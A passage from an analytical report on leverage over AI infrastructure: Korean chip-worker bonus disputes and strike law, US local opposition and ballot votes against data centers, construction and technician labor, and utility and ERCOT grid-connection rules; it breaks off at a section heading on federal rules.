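SK Hynix's workers have won large bonuses without striking. In September 2025, after their unions threatened to strike, the company agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses and removed the limit on individual payments. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, calculates that this could bring each employee about 700 million won (roughly $500,000) for 2026. That year's dispute was over how much of the bonus to pay in shares. In August the production workers' leaders accepted a deal, but the workers rejected it by 25 votes out of about 15,000, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결…함께 머리 맞대고 헤쳐 나갈 것"* ("SK Hynix settles after some 60 briefings"). In September they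 approved a revised deal that included more cash, as well as compensation if the shares fell.

### Samsung's first strike, in 2024

Samsung resisted unions for decades and had its first strike only in 2024. The National Samsung Electronics Union held a one-day walkout in June, then began a three-day strike on July 8 and extended it indefinitely. It wanted a larger raise and a clearer formula for bonuses. About 6,500 people took part by the union's count, roughly 5% of Samsung's workforce in South Korea. In early August the union sent them back to work without an agreement. Samsung reported no disruption to production, although the union said the strike had affected some lines.

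Automation helped Samsung keep the plants running. In a modern chip plant, vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between machines, and software decides where each wafer goes. Technicians are still needed to repair machines, replace parts and investigate defects, but a plant can often run for days before a shortage of technicians does much harm. When only a small minority of workers strikes, that delay is long and others can cover a large share of the work.

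The 2024 strike is weaker evidence about what would happen if most of the staff left. Managers can cover for one technician in twenty for a few weeks, but probably not for half of them, because faults would accumulate faster than the remaining staff could fix them. Nobody has tested how long Samsung's plants could run with so few staff.

### The dispute of 2026

By 2026, demand for AI chips had greatly increased what workers could ask for. Samsung's first-quarter operating profit was 57.2 trillion won ($38 billion), eight times as much as a year earlier, according to Newsday (2026). Samsung capped bonuses at half of an employee's annual salary, while SK Hynix had just removed its cap. Samsung's union said that SK Hynix workers had received bonuses more than three times as large as those of Samsung workers the year before.

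The unions first asked Samsung to set aside 20% of its operating profit for bonuses, then reduced the demand to 15%. They also wanted to end the limit on individual payments. Management offered 10% and wanted to keep the limit. In March, 93.1% of voting members approved a strike (Lim, 2026, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*). The unions planned an 18-day strike from May 21 to June 7, and about 48,000 members intended to take part (Shim and Yang, 2026, *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern*).

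Samsung asked a court in Suwon to restrict the strike. Korean law requires unions to keep safety equipment running during a strike and to continue work that prevents damage to equipment or spoilage of materials and products. On May 18 the court ruled that these duties covered exhaust and drainage systems, disaster prevention and wafer protection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*. It ordered the unions to keep normal staffing for this work or pay 100 million won (about $66,000) each for every day they violated the order. It also barred the largest union from occupying key facilities, but refused to stop the unions from urging employees to strike.

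The two sides disagreed about what "normal" meant. Samsung wanted about 7,000 people at work, nearly 9% of the chip division. The largest union argued that the order allowed weekend staffing, which would take fewer people, and that the strike could go ahead almost unhindered (Kim (2026), in *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*). Even on Samsung's reading, more than 70,000 employees in the division could have stopped work. The order mattered more for protecting wafers and equipment than for the number of people it kept at work. If the crews saved the wafers and equipment, Samsung would lose production during the strike but avoid some of the worst damage.

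Official mediation failed on May 20, the day before the planned strike. That afternoon Labor Minister Kim Young-hoon, a former labor activist, began mediating in person. The two sides reached a tentative deal at about 10:30 p.m., 90 minutes before the deadline, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*.

Samsung agreed to fund a new bonus for chip workers with 10.5% of an agreed measure of business performance, which the union described as operating profit. Individual payments have no limit. Samsung will pay the bonus in shares, Digital Today reports. Workers can sell a third of the shares immediately, a third after one year and the rest after two. The scheme lasts ten years, but pays out only if the chip division earns at least 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028, and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. Samsung also kept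 its existing bonus and raised wages by an average of 6.2%.

The new percentage was only half a point above management's offer, so the unions gained more from removing the limit. A union source told Shim and Yang that a memory worker with a base salary of 80 million won could expect about 626 million won ($416,000) in bonuses for the year. Nearly 74% of the more than 62,000 members who voted accepted the deal.

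### What the strike might have cost

Before the deal, estimates of the damage ranged from 18 trillion to 100 trillion won, partly because they measured different things.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Choi Seung-ho, leader of the largest union, in April | 18 trillion won | Operating profit lost in 18 days |
| The union, before the deadline | About 30 trillion won | Samsung's losses from the strike |
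| JP Morgan | More than 40 trillion won | Fall in operating profit over the year |
| Prime Minister Kim Min-seok | Up to 100 trillion won | Damage to the economy |

Samsung's chip division earned 142.9 trillion won in the first half of 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*. That is about 14 trillion won for every 18 days, and somewhat more by the second quarter, when profits were higher. If a strike stopped all chip production and Samsung could not make up the lost output later, the loss would roughly match Choi's April estimate, which 권 (2026) recalls in *[2026 국감] 최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"* ("Samsung union leader: we did not bargain on the premise of a strike").

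The union's later figure exceeds a month of the division's profit, and JP Morgan's is higher. An 18-day strike could cause losses that large only if production stayed low for weeks afterward, or if Samsung also lost customers or had to pay for damage.

The 100 trillion won figure equals more than three months of chip profits. It included harm outside Samsung, and Digital Today links estimates on this scale to damaged equipment and wafers. On May 18, the day after the prime minister's warning, the court ordered the unions to protect the equipment and wafers. If the unions had obeyed, losses near 100 trillion won would have been much less likely.

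All these estimates were probably high for a strike that left some lines running. The union wanted to show its strength, and the government was preparing the public for possible emergency measures, so both had reasons to emphasize large losses. Even so, a much smaller loss could have justified a settlement. At the chip division's first-half rate of profit, each percentage point in the bonus formula was worth nearly 3 trillion won a year, so the gap between 10% and 15% was about 14 trillion won a year. That was less than half the union's estimate of the damage from one strike. But management had to consider ten years of payments, which helps explain why it resisted for so long.

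### A divided union

The deal gave employees who make phones, televisions and appliances shares worth about 6 million won each, roughly a hundredth of what some chip workers could expect. About 18,000 people left the largest union, and on June 4 it lost its status as the company's first majority union, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026).

Chip workers' larger bonuses reflected their greater leverage. When memory prices rise, the chip division earns more, but the phone division pays more for its parts. In August the main union for consumer-device workers demanded 1,000 Samsung shares for each employee in their division, which would have cost the company more than 12 trillion won. Management refused, saying pay should follow each division's results. The device workers could point out that their division had supported chipmaking during earlier losses,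 but their strike would have threatened a much smaller profit than a strike by chip workers.

The largest union has since concentrated on chip workers. It refused to join other unions' common bargaining team for 2027, and in September it limited membership to the chip division. On December 1, it and the main consumer-device union submitted separate requests to bargain, listing 53,595 and 31,235 members respectively, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동* ("Samsung's two main unions demand talks at midnight"). If the unions can't agree on a representative, Korean law gives the role to any union with more than half of the participating unions' combined members. The largest union will therefore probably lead the talks, even though most Samsung employees no longer belong to it.

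The 2026 bonus is still in dispute. In early December the National Samsung Electronics Union, which led the 2024 strike, voted to reject the bonus clause and prepare legal action, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"* ("Samsung union refuses to ratify bonus; largest union calls deal valid"). Its chip-division delegates resigned in protest. A court had already dismissed a similar challenge from the consumer-device union, partly because that union had left the joint bargaining team before the vote. The largest union insists the agreement is valid, and Samsung plans to pay the bonus in early 2027.

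### New limits on strikes

The government responded to the dispute by trying to narrow the lawful reasons for a strike. A revised union law, in force since March 2026, had allowed disputes over management decisions that affect working conditions. On September 3 the labor ministry issued guidelines for applying the law. Under these guidelines, unions may still ask for a fixed share of profits, but employers don't have to bargain over it, and the ministry doesn't consider it a lawful reason to strike. Five days later the minister who had mediated the Samsung deal said the planned strike would have been illegal under these rules.

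The guidelines don't bind the courts (Lim, 2026, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*), and they don't cancel existing agreements. The ministry also accepts that employers may have to bargain over bonuses that aren't tied directly to profits (박, 2026, *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만"*, "Profit-share bonuses excluded from strikes, but labor and business both unhappy"), so a union could perhaps ask for a fixed sum instead of a percentage of profits. Still, a threat to strike is less credible when members don't know whether a court would protect them.

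The guidelines also cover demands beyond pay. In June the government announced plans for new chip plants in the country's southwest, with 800 trillion won ($589 billion) in corporate investment, and Samsung's largest union said it would try to negotiate over them. The ministry ruled this out unless the plans led to personnel restructuring, according to The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026). Similarly, it said workers can demand talks about specific job losses that follow a company's decision to introduce AI, but the decision itself isn't grounds for a strike.

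### Could chip workers use their leverage to influence AI?

Samsung's chip workers now have a strong financial reason to want AI development to continue. They will receive much of their pay in company shares, and they get none of the new bonus in any year the division misses its profit target. A union that tried to reduce chip sales to AI companies would be asking members to give up several years' salary.

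Their aims could change if the AI boom ended and the bonuses disappeared, but Samsung would then lose less from a stoppage, so workers would have less leverage. Chip workers could also come to oppose some uses of AI if their own jobs were threatened, but opposition to automation in Samsung's plants wouldn't necessarily extend to the models that its customers train.

Chip workers' unions sometimes have political aims. In July 2026 the Dutch union FNV called on workers at ASML and other manufacturers to strike against the government's plans for social security, according to NL Times' *Worker strike to disrupt operations at ASML, Bosch and other major companies* (2026). That campaign concerned social security payments that members might need themselves. Organizers who wanted to slow AI would have to persuade people to risk their income for a less direct benefit, and many would disagree that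 slowing AI was a benefit.

An 18-day strike at Samsung would also have delayed AI development only slightly. Samsung has a third of the market for high-bandwidth memory. If it had made none for 18 days and its rivals had not increased production, the world would have lost about 1.6% of a year's supply. Another month of lost production while the plants recovered would have raised the loss to a little over 4%. Lee Jun, an expert at a Korean economic research institute, told Newsday that a strike would probably have raised memory prices and delayed investment in AI data centers abroad. But frontier developers could have kept using the chips they already had and might have outbid phone makers for the remaining memory.

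A much longer strike would have a greater effect, especially if SK Hynix's workers joined it, but the Korean government would probably intervene. Samsung accounts for about a quarter of the country's exports. During the 2026 dispute, six large business groups asked the government to use its emergency arbitration power, and the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea warned of a worldwide shortage of memory chips.

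Under this power, the labor minister can halt a strike that threatens the national economy. Workers must stop striking at once and can't resume for 30 days, while a government commission mediates and, if mediation fails, can impose a binding settlement. Governments have rarely used the power. They last used it in 2005 against Korean Air's pilots, who returned to work after a four-day strike. In May 2026, the threat of its use pressured the union to settle before the strike began.

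The government can use emergency arbitration to order strikers back to work, but this would be less effective against employees who refused voluntary overtime or left for other companies. Samsung's largest union says that many workers in chip design and contract manufacturing, where bonuses are smaller than in memory, already want to change jobs (황 (2026), in *삼성전자 초기업노조 "내년 공동교섭단 없다"⋯DX에 분리교섭 제안*, or "Samsung's largest union rules out joint bargaining next year"). Workers who moved to another chipmaker, however, would probably still make chips for AI.

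## Host communities and construction workers

Residents who oppose a data center have leverage mainly because a developer needs local approvals before it can build. Unlike striking chip workers, they don't lose wages by refusing to cooperate.

### What a data center needs from a place

Most American towns and counties have zoning rules that limit how each piece of land can be used. Data center developers want large plots near power lines, often farmland, so they usually have to ask the town council or county board to rezone the site for industry. They may also need a special permit, which can limit noise or building height. If the land lies outside the city that would supply its water, the city may insist on annexing it first. State agencies issue other permits, such as those for exhaust from backup diesel generators.

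Developers often want tax relief too. In July 2026 the council of Clarksville, Arkansas, agreed to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm had begun building. Under this kind of deal, the city leases the project to the company, which makes agreed payments instead of ordinary property tax. Residents collected 425 signatures against each of the two ordinances and forced a vote (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Voters approved the bonds on December 1 (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Rejecting the bonds might have raised the company's costs, but the vote didn't decide whether it could build.

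### From a hearing to a refusal

Residents' opposition usually starts at the public hearings that local governments hold before voting on a rezoning. Council members need these residents' votes to keep their seats, and a developer that expects to lose may withdraw before the council votes.

In 2025 Caledonia, a village in southeastern Wisconsin, considered rezoning 244 acres of agricultural land for a Microsoft data center project. Officials called it Project Nova and at first didn't name the company. Residents objected at public meetings. In October, after identifying itself, Microsoft withdrew the proposal, citing the community's response, and said it would look for another site in the area. A few months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved plans for 15 more of its data centers. There is no public evidence that these replaced the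 Caledonia buildings, but the opposition in Caledonia didn't end Microsoft's growth in the county. Fortune (2026) reports that a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, was also withdrawn after protests and zoning changes.

If officials approve a project anyway, residents can sue, for example by arguing that the board gave too little notice of a hearing. In some states they can also force a recall, a vote on removing an official before the term ends. Opponents of a campus for OpenAI in Port Washington, Wisconsin, began a recall campaign against their mayor. In April 2026, 66% of the city's voters backed a rule requiring public approval of large tax deals for developers.

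A referendum can reverse the council's decision. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a list from an online encyclopedia of American politics, describes how residents of Wilmington, Ohio, challenged the rezoning of four parcels for a $6 billion data center. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, 35% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529. In November about 80% of voters rejected the rezoning.

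Elsewhere, petition and referendum rules kept residents from forcing a binding vote. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected a similar number but needed about 5,000. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. Public anger in these towns may still have been as strong as in Wilmington.

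### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ballotpedia's final total for the day was also 41. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ballotpedia's earlier counts were lower because measures were still qualifying. In September it counted 38 for the whole year, including 34 for November 3 (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*).

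Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot votes, but these votes differed greatly in force (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*).

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, usually on large data centers | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, future public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
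| Rejected land-use changes or negotiating terms for particular sites | 6 |
| Opposed data centers in a nonbinding vote | 9 |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 |

The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated the stricter reviews by 325 to 105. The result is weak evidence about whether residents wanted a data center. The city had approved one in 2025, and the proposed rules wouldn't have affected it, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

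Other votes may also have come too late for the projects that provoked them, because a developer that has started building with valid permits can usually finish. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters supported a ban. Organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect four Amazon buildings already going up nearby (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Rogelberg also writes that people in Ashville, Ohio, voted to block a campus under construction. But Bonatesta writes that they rejected the terms guiding the village's negotiations with the developer, which might not be enough to stop the work.

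Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the rejections to anger over utility costs and pollution. A company that solved those problems might win over some of these voters.

### Moratoria with and without a project

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new large data centers. Its legislature had passed a one-year pause, but on July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order instead, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The governor's office explains in *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* that the state will withhold environmental permits for up to a year while it writes rules to protect the environment and electricity customers. The pause applies to data centers above 50 megawatts that don't yet have permits,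 according to The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reports that the order halts $10 billion of development, but much of that investment could resume once the rules are ready.

Maine had earlier come within one House vote of a statewide data center ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, which also found moratorium proposals in 14 states. Maine voters approved three local moratoria in November, and the town of Hollis will vote on another on December 8.

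Many places have refused data centers before anyone proposed one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months.
- Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached neighboring communities.
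- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota.

Refusing early is easier because no applicant has spent money that it might sue to recover, and no construction crew is waiting for work. But a moratorium matters only if it removes a site that a company might otherwise have used, as Superior's could if Hermantown turned Google away. Communities that refuse the same company in this way form a coalition in Emerson's sense, although they may never have spoken to one another. Ohio's 125 local moratoria could therefore hinder developers a lot or very little, depending on how many of those places have good access to electricity.

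### What the counts of blocked projects measure

Data Center Watch, which publishes a widely quoted count of disputed projects, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, a climate company, counts only cancellations after community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments denied seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap Pro, a research service, measured cancellations by electricity demand, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight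 Back*.

| Source | Period | Projects | Size | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |
| Heatmap Pro | All of 2025 | At least 25 | At least 4.7 gigawatts | Canceled |

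Data Center Watch combines delays with cancellations, so a campus that opens six months late can count as much as one that never opens. Its dollar figures are based on developers' announcements, and some developers would never have built everything they announced. 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, owns Data Center Watch and sells its detailed reports. The company benefits when investors worry about local opposition, and outsiders have to buy the project-level data to check the figures.

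It is also hard to tell what caused a delay, because a project might face both angry neighbors and a two-year wait for a transformer, and either could be enough to hold it up. Latitude Media reports that 26% of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, and quotes an analyst at the research firm Sightline Climate who mentions shortages of labor and equipment. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, warned that up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 could be late. The research firm SemiAnalysis agrees that delays are real but objects that such estimates count unfounded announcements as firm plans.

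### Where refused projects go

Some developers have overcome a community's refusal without changing sites. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a campus that OpenAI would use. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Small communities can be unable to afford such lawsuits, and the township settled. Construction then began on the project, which Fortune (2026) values at $16 billion.

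Other developers have changed their plans. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a campus that would have used city water for cooling. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the site, which remained outside the city limits, but switched to a design that needs much less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract that December.

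The federal government offers another way around local opposition. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers and make federal land available for them. Local zoning has little force on federal land, but the order didn't overturn zoning decisions about private land. Trump has since said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026).

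A count of cancellations doesn't show how often developers then built elsewhere, but total construction gives a rough indication. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that building continued to increase despite the moratoria and cancellations. Local opposition has therefore not reversed the growth, though it might have slowed it.

Heatmap Pro counted 4.7 gigawatts of canceled data center capacity in 2025, more than twice the 1.9 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of that year. But the canceled projects would have opened over several years and served many companies. They also equal only about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need by 2035.

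Fast growth also shortens the delay from losing a site. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in each of the two years to the end of 2025. If a developer growing at that rate permanently lost a tenth of its planned capacity, it would reach any given size about five weeks late. Losing a quarter would delay it by about three months. Refusals would have to remove a large share of all usable sites, and keep removing them, to delay a frontier developer by a year.

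### Electricians and other building workers

Construction workers have leverage over a site even after officials have approved it. Electricians matter most, because a data center consists largely of equipment for delivering power and keeping it on during a blackout. Their union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, estimates that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of a data center's construction costs. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so contractors can't train replacements during a dispute. In January 2026 the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that the American construction industry would need 349,000 more workers that year.

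Construction delays can be very expensive if the chips are ready. Suppose a company is waiting to install $10 billion worth of chips with a useful life of five years. Each month of delay wastes about $170 million of their value, unless the company can use the chips somewhere else.

Other trades can also hold up a site. In the Seattle area, more than 300 concrete drivers struck from late 2021 until April 2022. Concrete sets within hours, so builders couldn't stockpile it, and work slowed on projects including Microsoft's campus. But many of the builders disrupted by the strike had no power to settle it, and the drivers went back to work before they had a new contract.

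Building unions have mostly used their leverage to get work on data centers rather than to block construction. They often seek a project labor agreement, a contract that sets pay and conditions for everyone on a site before hiring begins. In these agreements, the union usually promises not to strike until the project is finished, in exchange for a guaranteed share of the jobs through its hiring hall.

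Data center projects can set unions against residents. The Saline developer promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs, and building unions supported Project Blue while many Tucson residents fought it. Residents would live beside the buildings for decades, whereas an electrician may work there for two years and then need another project. A moratorium means fewer future jobs for the electrician, even if the current one is safe.

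The two groups have cooperated elsewhere. In 1971 residents of a Sydney suburb asked the New South Wales Builders Labourers Federation to help save Kelly's Bush, land where a company planned to build houses. The union refused to work there. When the company threatened to use nonunion labor, workers on one of its office buildings said they would never finish that building. The company gave up, and the union imposed more than 40 similar "green bans" over the next few years.

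The Australian union dominated building work in Sydney during a construction boom, so the company had few other people to hire. By contrast, only about a tenth of American construction workers belong to a union, and if they refused a job, a contractor could try to hire nonunion crews instead. The shortage of electricians would make that slow and expensive, but union leaders would first have to persuade members to turn down some of the best-paid work available.

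### The technicians who run the sites

A data center needs far fewer workers once it is built, often a few hundred or less. Technicians replace failed chips and cables, maintain the cooling system and test the backup generators. They know the site well, and a large training run creates a lot of work for them. Meta reported that while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware problems caused roughly 78% of these interruptions.

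Yet only three of the interruptions to Meta's training run needed much human intervention, because software restarted the run and worked around most faults. If every hardware failure had disabled an eight-chip server and nobody had repaired any of them, Meta would have lost about 16% of its chips by the end of the run. The real loss would probably have been smaller, since many faults disappear after a restart. A technicians' strike would therefore slow a training run gradually, unless something serious failed, such as the cooling system. Managers would have time to bring in contractors or move work to another site, though few other sites could accommodate a run that fills one of the largest campuses.

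## Electric utilities and grid regulators

A company with land, a building permit and a construction crew still needs someone to supply its data center with electricity. Utilities and their regulators can leave a finished building without power, but they usually attach conditions to a connection instead of refusing it.

### How a data center gets power

The company first tells the local utility where it wants power, how much and from what date. Engineers then use computer models to test whether nearby lines and transformers could carry the load, and whether the grid would stay stable if the whole site suddenly switched off. They need accurate data about the site's equipment, which developers often fail to provide. By August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid, had reviewed 290 developers' models and found only about 18% acceptable at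 first (ERCOT, 2026).

Projects wait in a queue for these studies because each result depends on which other projects go ahead. A developer unsure which site will get power first may apply for several, so the queue includes projects that nobody will build. Cobler (2026) reports in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* that ERCOT said its own demand forecasts were wrong because so many data centers had applied prematurely.

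If the grid needs new lines or substations, building them can take years. The developer and the utility also sign a contract on capacity and payments, usually under rates a state commission has approved. Finally, the site needs permission to switch on.

| Step | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Utility | Reject an incomplete application, ask for a fee or proof of land |
| Engineering study | Utility, regional grid operator | Find that the grid can't serve the site yet, demand better data |
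| Queue | Grid operator, under rules that regulators approve | Set the order, remove projects, pause the queue |
| Upgrades | Utility, state commission | Delay the work, deny approval for a line, decide who pays |
| Contract | Utility, state commission | Require deposits, minimum payments or cuts in shortages |
| Switching on | Utility, grid operator | Withhold final approval |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states and wholesale power sales. A governor usually has no formal role in the process, but often appoints the state commissioners and can pressure them.

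### Why utilities seldom refuse

A private utility generally has a monopoly on delivering power in its territory. In return, it has to serve customers there who accept the approved terms. It can tell a data center to wait for a new line, but it normally can't refuse service over objections to the data center's business.

Many utilities also profit from cooperating, because regulators let them earn a return on the money they invest in equipment. Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation, funded half by shareholders and half by loans. If the state commission allows a 10% return on the shareholders' half, the utility's allowed profit rises by $5 million in the first year. Customers also pay the interest on the loans, say $2.5 million, and a fortieth of the construction cost, another $2.5 million. The substation therefore adds $10 million to that year's bills, not counting taxes and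 upkeep. On the same terms, a $2 billion power plant would add $100 million to profit and $200 million to bills.

Suppose the utility built the substation for a 500-megawatt data center that pays only for the share it uses. If the data center uses 200 megawatts, it pays $4 million and other customers pay the remaining $6 million, which is $12 per household if there are 500,000 households. The power plant would add $240 per household. Shareholders still get their return if regulators consider the investment prudent. A data center that arrives on time and uses the power it ordered could instead lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of existing lines.

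In Ohio and much of Texas, utilities own the wires but not the power plants, so the cost of generation reaches households through market prices. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in the future. The price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26, partly because of expected demand from data centers. Customers across the region bear that cost even if no data center opens near them.

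### Deposits, minimum payments and pauses

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped accepting new data center loads in March 2023 because its transmission lines were running out of capacity. In July 2025 the state commission approved a large-load tariff, a special set of rates and conditions, and the utility ended the pause. Under the tariff, new data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a start-up period of up to four years. Developers must also show that they can afford the project, and they must pay a fee if they leave early.

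In the substation example, an 85% minimum would raise the data center's payment from $4 million to $8.5 million and cut the cost to each household from $12 to $3. The tariff also reduced data center requests to AEP Ohio from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Many of the dropped projects were probably speculative or duplicates of applications elsewhere, so the decline doesn't mean the tariff prevented 17 gigawatts of construction. The remaining requests were still nearly seven times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

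Texas requires a financial commitment of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. For a one-gigawatt campus, that is $50 million, which is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars the campus and its chips would cost. But a speculator who reserved a gigawatt at each of five sites would have to commit $250 million.

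Some rules also require data centers to use less power in shortages. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, large new customers must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in a grid emergency. This may have little effect on a developer if emergencies are rare. Fifty hours without power is less than 0.6% of a year, and a developer can save a training run's progress and restart it later. Customers using a finished model, however, would need service from another site during the outage.

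A pause on new connections is stricter and can last for years. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in about 2021. In December 2025, the Irish regulator adopted a policy that allows new ones if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

### The Texas pause of August 2026

In an August 3 letter, Governor Abbott (2026) told the Texas Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers seeking connections before any more could move forward. He wrote that any project that failed the audit "must be denied". ERCOT was considering about 474 gigawatts of requests, more than five times its grid's record demand, and data centers accounted for about 90% of them.

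The letter cites no law that empowers a governor to stop grid connections. The only statute it names is the state's General Appropriations Act, which provided for a survey of data centers' water and power use. Inside Climate News reports that only 28 companies had responded to the survey. The order took effect because the agencies carried it out with their own powers. The governor appoints the members of the commission that oversees ERCOT. ERCOT announced the same day that it would hold back its decisions on large projects, and on August 20 the commission approved the deadline changes ERCOT had requested, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

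ERCOT was already preparing to check many of these projects. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that the commission had approved rules in June creating Batch Zero, a one-time study that considers customers of 75 megawatts or more together. The study sorts projects into those ERCOT has already studied enough, those it still has to study, and those that don't qualify. Depending on their category, developers have to show that they control the land, have ordered equipment or have hired builders. An ERCOT official said it had planned a similar audit for later in the process, and the governor's order brought it forward.

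Abbott wrote on social media that he had halted "up to 1,800 data center projects" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*). But 1,800 was the number of projects waiting for a connection, and many would not need one for years. About 300 were in Batch Zero. The wider survey covered more than 400 data centers, including smaller projects, and asked about water, noise and public subsidies (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

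The pause most directly affected 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines that were due to connect by the end of 2026 and needed only ERCOT's final approval. Together they expected to use 6.6 gigawatts at their peak over the next five years. Data centers below 75 megawatts and other kinds of large customers could still connect. Because developers could also keep building, the law firm Gibson Dunn concluded in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was not a moratorium on data center development.

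For many other projects, the pause may cause no delay. ERCOT didn't ask to postpone its April 9, 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results, though it said it might have to. It also arranged for up to 23 projects that hoped to connect in the first half of 2027 to enter a required stability study early, so that the audit alone wouldn't make them miss their dates. These developers would have been waiting anyway, which counts as a buffer in the formula for harm.

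ERCOT gave projects provisional classifications on September 3, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). As of early December, the audit was due to end with two reports on December 10 and a commission meeting on December 17. If ERCOT keeps to that schedule, projects that were ready in August will have waited about four and a half months. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) describes the audit as already complete in November, which conflicts with ERCOT's timetable.

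The order also shows how officials' dependence on voters, which Piven emphasizes, can affect the grid. Abbott was running for reelection, and a June poll had found 56% of Texans opposed to data centers in their own communities. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had called the audit a late response to public concern. According to Focal News, she has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January. It isn't clear how much data centers contributed to Abbott's defeat, and in September Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

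The state legislature also meets in January. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, expects the commission to ask legislators for more authority over data centers.

### Federal rules and the PJM grid

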